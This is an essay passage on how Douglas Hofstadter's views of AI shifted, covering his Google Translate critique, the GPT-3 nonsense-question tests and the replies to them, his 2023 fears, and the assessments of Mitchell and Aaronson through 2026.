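He sounded much calmer in print. The Atlantic published his essay on Google's translation program in January 2018, and ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018) excerpts it. After chess and music, he no longer assumed that a hard task needs a mind. He asked whether a program might translate well without understanding anything, and then tried some examples.

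One passage describes a couple who have two of everything: his car and her car, his and her towels, "his library and hers". French possessives agree in gender with the thing owned, not its owner. *Voiture* (car) is feminine, so "his car" and "her car" both become *sa voiture*. Google Translate wrote *sa voiture et sa voiture*, and did the same with the towels. It translated "hers" as *les nôtres* (ours). A translator who pictures the couple sees that the contrast is lost and restores it with *sa voiture à lui* (his) and *sa voiture à elle* (hers), as Hofstadter did.

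The test is well made because *sa voiture* correctly translates each phrase on its own, so only someone who keeps the whole scene in mind can tell that the sentence is wrong. A Chinese example in Hofstadter (2018) requires knowledge of history. The scholar Qian Zhongshu, who had joined a committee translating Mao, joked that a friend took him for an adviser in the emperor's southern study. The old title for that post ends in a word that literally means "walk", and Google Translate produced "South study walking".

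Critics mostly accepted the faults Hofstadter found but questioned the conclusions he drew from them. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) agrees that the program fell short of good human translators, but holds that Hofstadter is badly wrong about AI. *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) remarks that he was criticising the program for translating less well than he does. That is a high standard, and failing to meet it in 2018 is little evidence about later programs.

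Four years later, in 2022, Hofstadter wrote that neural networks "translate complex, highly idiomatic passages in a split second". This put him in much the same position as after Deep Blue. Either the networks had begun to understand language, or translation was a poorer test of understanding than he had thought. He did not say which, and turned to a different test.

### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

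The sentence about translation comes from Hofstadter's June 2022 article in The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. The article's main evidence is nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender put to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave 18 hours and 33 minutes. Asked when someone had transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a violin will break into four parts if a jelly bean lands on it.

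Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because the model had no idea that it had no idea. He concluded that its fluent prose had a huge amount of absorbed text behind it but no concepts. In his view, most people missed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in the text. He left open the possibility that a network that could also see, hear and act might form real concepts. He wrote that consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that.

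The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took part in an email debate about language models at the time. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalled that Hofstadter, Pinker, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

The quickest reply came from rictic, a user of the discussion site LessWrong. GPT-3 continues a text in a likely way, and a question that begins "When was" is usually followed by a date. So in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, rictic instructed the model in advance to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense and to answer normally if it was about something that had actually happened. He tossed a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense, left the settings at their defaults and published his only attempt. He reported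 that GPT-3 then reliably told the two kinds apart. He also pointed out that a Sudanese refugee had very nearly crossed the Channel on foot in 2015, through the tunnel.

In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) reported the same effect with two of Hofstadter's own questions. When he first asked them, without telling GPT-3 that it could call a question nonsense, it gave a Channel record of 10 hours and 33 minutes and said the bridge was moved in 1978. When he added to the prompt that it would reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions, it did so for both, and it still correctly answered that the 1992 Olympics were in Barcelona. He suggested that the model mirrors its questioner, and that Hofstadter got nonsense answers because he had asked nonsense questions.

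The best source for counts is *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, an earlier trial of the same kind of prompt, with examples included. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones nobody could have answered, such as what the writer had in his pocket.

### What the two kinds of test can show

Hofstadter and Bender showed how GPT-3 responded when the prompt didn't warn that a question might be nonsense. This is useful because users don't usually give such a warning. But failing under one prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. The instruction to say "yo be real" contains no information about bridges or Egypt, so the model must already have had whatever it used to reject the bridge question.

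Does that amount to having concepts? A commenter on rictic's post gave a good reason for doubt, which is that the warning makes the task much easier. Suppose a model normally treats one question in 10,000 as nonsense, and needs to be 80 per cent sure before it objects. The odds have to rise from 1 to 9,999 against to 4 to 1 in favour, so the evidence in the question must be strong enough to multiply them by

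4 × 9,999 = 39,996.

If the warning has already raised the probability to one in three, the odds start at 1 to 2, and the evidence need only multiply them by 8. These figures are invented, but the warning does greatly reduce the evidence needed. A crude cue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" rarely occurring in the same sentence, might supply a factor of 8, but a factor of 40,000 probably requires some understanding of what presidents and numbers are.

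Ernest Davis, whose review of GEB had found the chess forecast far-fetched, suspected that GPT-3 was sorting the ordinary from the unusual rather than sense from nonsense. To test this, Davis (2022) asked it questions that were odd but meaningful, and let it answer "I don't know". GPT-3 said "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable, and noted that his sample was very small.

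GPT-3 made similar mistakes in the earlier trial. The prompt contained a nonsense question about rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 then also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" It accepted the question of whether a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox as sensible, and answered yes.

Hofstadter was wrong to infer from nine answers that GPT-3 had no concepts, but rictic's result doesn't show that it had firm ones. The evidence fits a model that had learned a good deal about which things go together, but used that knowledge unevenly and, by default, did not use it to challenge the questions it was asked.

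That default soon changed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, commenters on rictic's post reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples correctly without any special instruction. The answers from more recent versions are that nobody can walk across the Channel because it is water, that the Golden Gate Bridge has never been to Egypt, and that a jelly bean would bounce off a violin. These questions are now a weak test because they have been in print since 2022 and later models may have been trained on them. Current models also rarely treat new, equally crude nonsense as true, though they can still accept a false premise subtle enough to sound plausible.

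## The alarm of 2023 and how far he changed his mind

In June 2022 Hofstadter wrote that GPT-3 had no concepts and that machine consciousness was at least decades away. A year later he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim that OpenAI's newer systems, ChatGPT and GPT-4, seemed to be thinking and might already be slightly conscious. Her partner, Scott Kim, had been one of the friends around Hofstadter while he wrote GEB. In the interview, *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), she asked which ideas from the book matter most today. He answered that the main question is still what an "I" is, and then reasoned from the meaning of words to the consciousness of machines.

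### From symbols to consciousness

He began with a program he had written in the mid-1960s. It produced English sentences by taking a random path through a network of grammatical rules and putting a random noun, verb or adverb in each slot. Some of the results were funny and some sounded fairly sensible, but he felt there was no meaning behind them and wondered what was missing.

His answer, worked out in GEB, is that symbols have meaning when they track something in the world. The words in his program didn't track anything. But if a system's words match real things "in a very coherent, consistent way, over a long time", he told Kim, people come to accept that the words mean something. He thought chatbots now did this much of the time. They still made absurd mistakes, such as ChatGPT's "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (if *n* is 1, the number is 4). But the mistakes were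 becoming rarer, and he felt he had to accept what followed. Meaning implies ideas, he reasoned, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said we don't know where on it we are.

Deep Blue is an awkward case for this argument. Its symbols for kings and bishops tracked the position on the board perfectly. Hofstadter's first step implies that those symbols had meaning, and his last implies that the machine was slightly conscious, yet in 1996 he had concluded that it won without thinking. He could reply that consciousness comes in degrees and that a machine tracking only 64 squares has almost none. But then "some degree of consciousness" might apply to a thermostat, and is too weak a conclusion to explain his alarm.

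He was alarmed by the idea that language models are much further along the slope. His evidence was mostly his own impressions of them. The automated voice at the drugstore that says "gotcha" seemed to him purely mechanical, but with ChatGPT he felt there was something that "merits the word I". Such impressions are unreliable, as Hofstadter had warned when he wrote about GPT-3.

### "Five years" or "20 years"

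Hofstadter told Kim that he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and had never imagined that they would overtake it. Then machines began to reach goals he had thought unreachable. He listed Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, the programs that beat top Go players, better translation, intelligible answers to difficult questions, and poetry.

Deep Blue belongs on this list even though Hofstadter had dismissed it in 2013. It showed that his chess forecast was wrong, which mattered especially once other forecasts of his failed too. After several such surprises, the most likely explanation was that he had been overestimating how much of a mind these tasks require.

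Language models also surprised him because they are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass in one direction only, and he would never have expected deep thinking from one. He told Kim that this "just shows that I'm naive", and that perhaps the human mind is less complex than he had believed when he wrote GEB. This was close to what he had feared at Google in 2014, that a "bag of tricks" would be enough. But a network with a simple design can still become complex, just as a brain grows from a genome far too small to list all its connections. Training fills the network with billions of numbers that nobody can interpret in detail, which fits GEB's speculation that an intelligent program would be too deep and murky for anyone to understand fully.

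Hofstadter didn't think the chatbots of 2023 were more intelligent than people, because they made too many mistakes. But they knew far more and could do in a second what took him an hour, and he expected them to overtake us soon. When Kim asked what frightened him, he said that part of him thought this would happen in "five years", part of him thought "20 years", and part of him had no idea. He found it conceivable, though not clear, that the machines would destroy humanity. If they didn't, they might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He said that handing over to our successors might have been all right over hundreds of years, but not over a few.

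His range of 2028 to 2043 was in line with the forecasting site Metaculus, which at the time predicted general AI in 2033, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023).

### The call from David Brooks

The New York Times columnist David Brooks heard the podcast and phoned Hofstadter. In *'Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed'* (Brooks, 2023), he says that ChatGPT is "scaring the daylights out of me" and that he is jittery almost every moment of the day. Hofstadter also gave Brooks a better argument than the one about symbols.

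Hofstadter has long held that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a complicated situation, and that people mostly do this by analogy. Brooks's example is a columnist who learns that you haven't read his column and says he never wanted you to read it anyway. You think "sour grapes", although the conversation has nothing to do with fruit, because you recognise a pattern you have met in different situations. Hofstadter said that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time, and he asked how anyone could say that it wasn't thinking.

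This argument is stronger because Hofstadter had chosen the test in advance. He had studied analogy for decades and had called it central to thought long before any machine was good at it. When machines improved, he accepted the result instead of looking for a new test, so nobody can fairly accuse him of the AI effect here. The evidence is the weak point, because he gave Brooks his impression of what the systems could do, without measurements, and systems can easily learn some familiar analogies from text.

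Brooks objected that the models were "piggybacking on human thought". People learn through experience and put some of what they learn into words, and the models learn only from the words. That may well explain where a model's ability comes from, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it. Most of us also learned what we know about Antarctica from other people's words. Brooks admitted that he now believed his view "a lot less fervently". This doubt doesn't seem to have lasted. A year later, in *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't* (2024), he wrote that AI would never be able to replace us.

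### An essay in his name and a letter about consciousness

That same July, Hofstadter sounded like a sceptic again. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI* (The Atlantic, 2023), he wrote that a reader, Sami Al-Suwailem, had asked GPT-4 to write a one-page essay called "Why Did I Write GEB?" in Hofstadter's voice. In GPT-4's version, Hofstadter studied Gödel, Escher and Bach, saw a common thread in their work and built the book on it.

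Hofstadter called GPT-4's account of how he came to write *Gödel, Escher, Bach* "a travesty from top to bottom". In fact, at 14 he read a short book on Gödel's proof and sensed a connection with the mystery of the self. His first manuscript, written in about a month in 1973, contained no Bach, Escher or dialogues. He added Bach after calling one of his later dialogues "Fugue" on a whim, and Escher after his father said the book needed pictures.

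Hofstadter was right about the text, but it is a poor test of GPT-4's ability. GPT-4 began by warning that it had no access to the book. A human ghostwriter who hadn't read Hofstadter's own account would also have had to guess, though a good one would have refused or asked him. Hofstadter also wrote that language models in general "do not think up original ideas" and only rehash what they have absorbed. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Kim, though the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since an idea doesn't have to be original.

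Hofstadter was no less alarmed in the essay than in the interview, however. He called language models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery. He combined fear and doubt again in *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late* (The Atlantic, 2023). There he called a runaway intelligence explosion the scariest thing about AI, but said that translation machines have "no inner life".

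Hofstadter's most sceptical-sounding letter appeared in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* (2025), published by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. Hofstadter was replying to a reader who had sent him passages from language models as evidence that the models were becoming conscious. He wrote that he had received dozens of similar emails, all treating recursion as "some kind of holy grail". One passage included the equation "Trust x Recognition = Alignment", and he asked what multiplying trust by recognition could possibly mean. He found no "genuine thinking" in any of the passages and warned the reader about the Eliza effect, people's tendency to read understanding into a program's fluent words.

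In the letter, Hofstadter judged the passages in front of him. He did not discuss how capable language models are at other tasks or whether they are dangerous. A model can write empty prose about its own awakening and still be good at translation or mathematics.

But one part of the letter does conflict with the 2023 interview. He wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, such as suffering, joy and the fear of death. The steps he had set out for Kim required only that a system's words track the world. If he now thinks physical experience is necessary, a program that has only dealt with text can't be an "I", however clever it is.

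### Reversal, old fear or continued doubt

Brooks thought Hofstadter had reversed himself. Brooks had found the podcast through a newsletter headlined "Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & A.I. Risk". He remembered Hofstadter's 2018 essay on the faults of Google Translate, and concluded that ChatGPT and similar systems had "radically altered" Hofstadter's thinking in the five years since.

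But the 2018 essay was a poor guide to Hofstadter's state of mind. According to Mitchell, he had told a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. On this reading, in 2023 he made public a fear he had held privately for years.

Horgan's June 2025 interview contains some evidence that the fear is older still. Hofstadter recalled that in about 1993 he wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether our machine successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether it should be 2033. A title isn't a forecast, but he made the largest cut, of 400 years, in the 1990s, long before chatbots like ChatGPT.

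In 2025 Hofstadter told Horgan that "all of today's AI, taken as a whole" still scared him, and he compared humanity to a driver who speeds up on entering thick fog. Someone who had read only the 2025 letter, which Marcus introduced as "compassionate but skeptical", might think that Hofstadter had gone back to his opinion of GPT-3.

I think each reading is partly right, because Hofstadter has changed his mind about some subjects and not others. His views have changed most clearly on what machines can do and how soon. In GEB he was unsure whether the idea of superintelligence made sense, and in 2014 he was still very sceptical of forecasts that it would arrive within decades. By 2023 he thought machines might overtake us in five years, and in 2025 he called an intelligence explosion "very possible".

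He has gone back and forth on meaning and consciousness. In 2022 he saw no concepts in GPT-3. In June 2023 he thought GPT-4 was probably thinking, but a month later he saw no inner life in translation programs, and in 2025 he found no genuine thinking in the passages he read. His opinion seems to depend a good deal on which text he has just read. He has kept his underlying principle that a machine with the right organisation could have a mind.

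Hofstadter has hardly changed his mind about whether machines that could write real music or literature would be a good thing. He already dreaded them in 1996 and still does, but by 2023 he had come to expect them soon.

### Melanie Mitchell's view in 2026

Mitchell, his former student, remains more sceptical. She told Benjamin Riley, in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), that coping with novelty requires models of how the world works, and that analogy is a large part of this. She did not think language models had that capacity yet. She also objected to people describing AI systems as sentient, devious or scheming.

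In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could achieve so much. But she wants better experiments. One system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers very well, but someone ran a control and found that it could answer them without seeing the diagrams. She also found that a model can write a coherent short story and then fail in strange ways when asked about it. So she prefers to treat understanding as having several dimensions, where a system may do well on one and badly on another.

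This approach would help with Hofstadter's argument, which goes from meaning to ideas to thinking as if all three came together. A model may use analogies well and still be unable to keep track of its own story.

Mitchell also compared AI's recent successes in mathematics with Deep Blue's win in 1997, which did not lead to much in other fields. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a language model that proves theorems may also write software and translate novels. She argues more convincingly that many scientific questions are not well formulated and have no equivalent of a proof.

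### Does thinking need a loop?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had been more impressed by GPT-3 than Hofstadter was, thinks recent AI has refuted a central idea that he and many other readers took from GEB. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), he wrote that AI now beats most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into it. The models can discuss themselves because they learned to discuss everything. In his view, recent AI has instead supported the old idea that intelligence is largely prediction, and that predicting well means finding patterns that allow a shorter description of the data.

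One reply is that a language model does contain a loop when it is running. The network takes in a text and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The program chooses one, adds it to the text and runs the whole text through the network again. Each pass goes in one direction, but the output of one becomes part of the input to the next. If the network has 100 layers and writes 1,000 words one at a time, the longest chain of steps is

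100 × 1,000 = 100,000,

and each step can depend on the one before. So Hofstadter's surprise rested on half the picture. He was thinking of a single pass, and a chatbot makes hundreds or thousands of them to write an answer.

However, the loop carries little information. Later passes can look up some of the network's earlier intermediate results, but the final result of one pass reaches the start of the next only as the chosen word. A choice among 100,000 possible words carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers inside each layer can hold.

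Aaronson anticipated this reply and dismissed the loop as "just dynamical feedback". He is right that feedback isn't enough, since a thermostat has feedback and doesn't refer to itself. But a model that rereads its half-finished proof and writes that the third step is wrong is commenting on its own work, which comes closer to what GEB calls jumping out of the system.

GEB's main example provides a better reply. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead designed the formal system of their *Principia Mathematica* to keep self-reference out, and Gödel showed that it was there anyway, a story Hofstadter also told Kim. Since the self-reference in this example arose against its designers' wishes, GEB can hardly be read as saying that engineers must put it in on purpose, and Aaronson concedes that the book never said so. Still, Hofstadter's astonishment at feed-forward networks suggests that he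 had expected the machinery itself to contain loops, so Aaronson's criticism does apply to him.

Aaronson also doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up with GEB would find strange loops a useful way to think about language models. The doubt is fair, because nobody has yet used the idea to predict what these models can or can't do. He doesn't rule out that self-reference has something to do with consciousness.

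### Humans and machines at the end of 2026

The best evidence that machines are overtaking people comes from mathematics. By July 2026 an AI model had solved the unit distance problem, one of many that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, who interviewed Mitchell for Quanta Magazine, said the model combined two parts of mathematics in a way nobody had really tried before. He believes people will very soon no longer be at the forefront of mathematics and science.

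This result counts against Hofstadter's 2023 statement that language models do not think up original ideas, at least as a description of current systems. Even Mitchell told Strogatz she considers it creative to combine two unexpected things and get something that works. But she wondered how many wrong paths the model had followed first, and how it identified the right one. It reminded her of an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which generated hundreds of mathematical ideas and left a person to pick the few interesting ones.

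Machines have been slower to take over whole jobs. As an example, Mitchell recalled that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people not to train as radiologists because AI would take the jobs within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. AI systems can beat doctors on tests of reading scans, but Mitchell pointed out that the job is much more open-ended than a series of well-defined tasks.

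One likely reason for the contrast is that proofs can be checked, so developers can train a model on clear successes and failures, while open-ended work often can't be checked this way. The shortage of radiologists is only weak evidence about what AI can do, because hospitals and regulators also decide how much work to give to machines. It is better evidence that a forecast of "five years" can fail even when machines do well on tests.

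Three and a half years after the interview, machines have not far surpassed people. Nor have they become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches, as Hofstadter feared. Mathematicians can still follow how a model solved Erdős's problem. The earlier end of his range, June 2028, is a year and a half away. In mathematics, five years now looks like a reasonable guess. For open-ended jobs such as a radiologist's, the evidence doesn't yet favour five years over 20.
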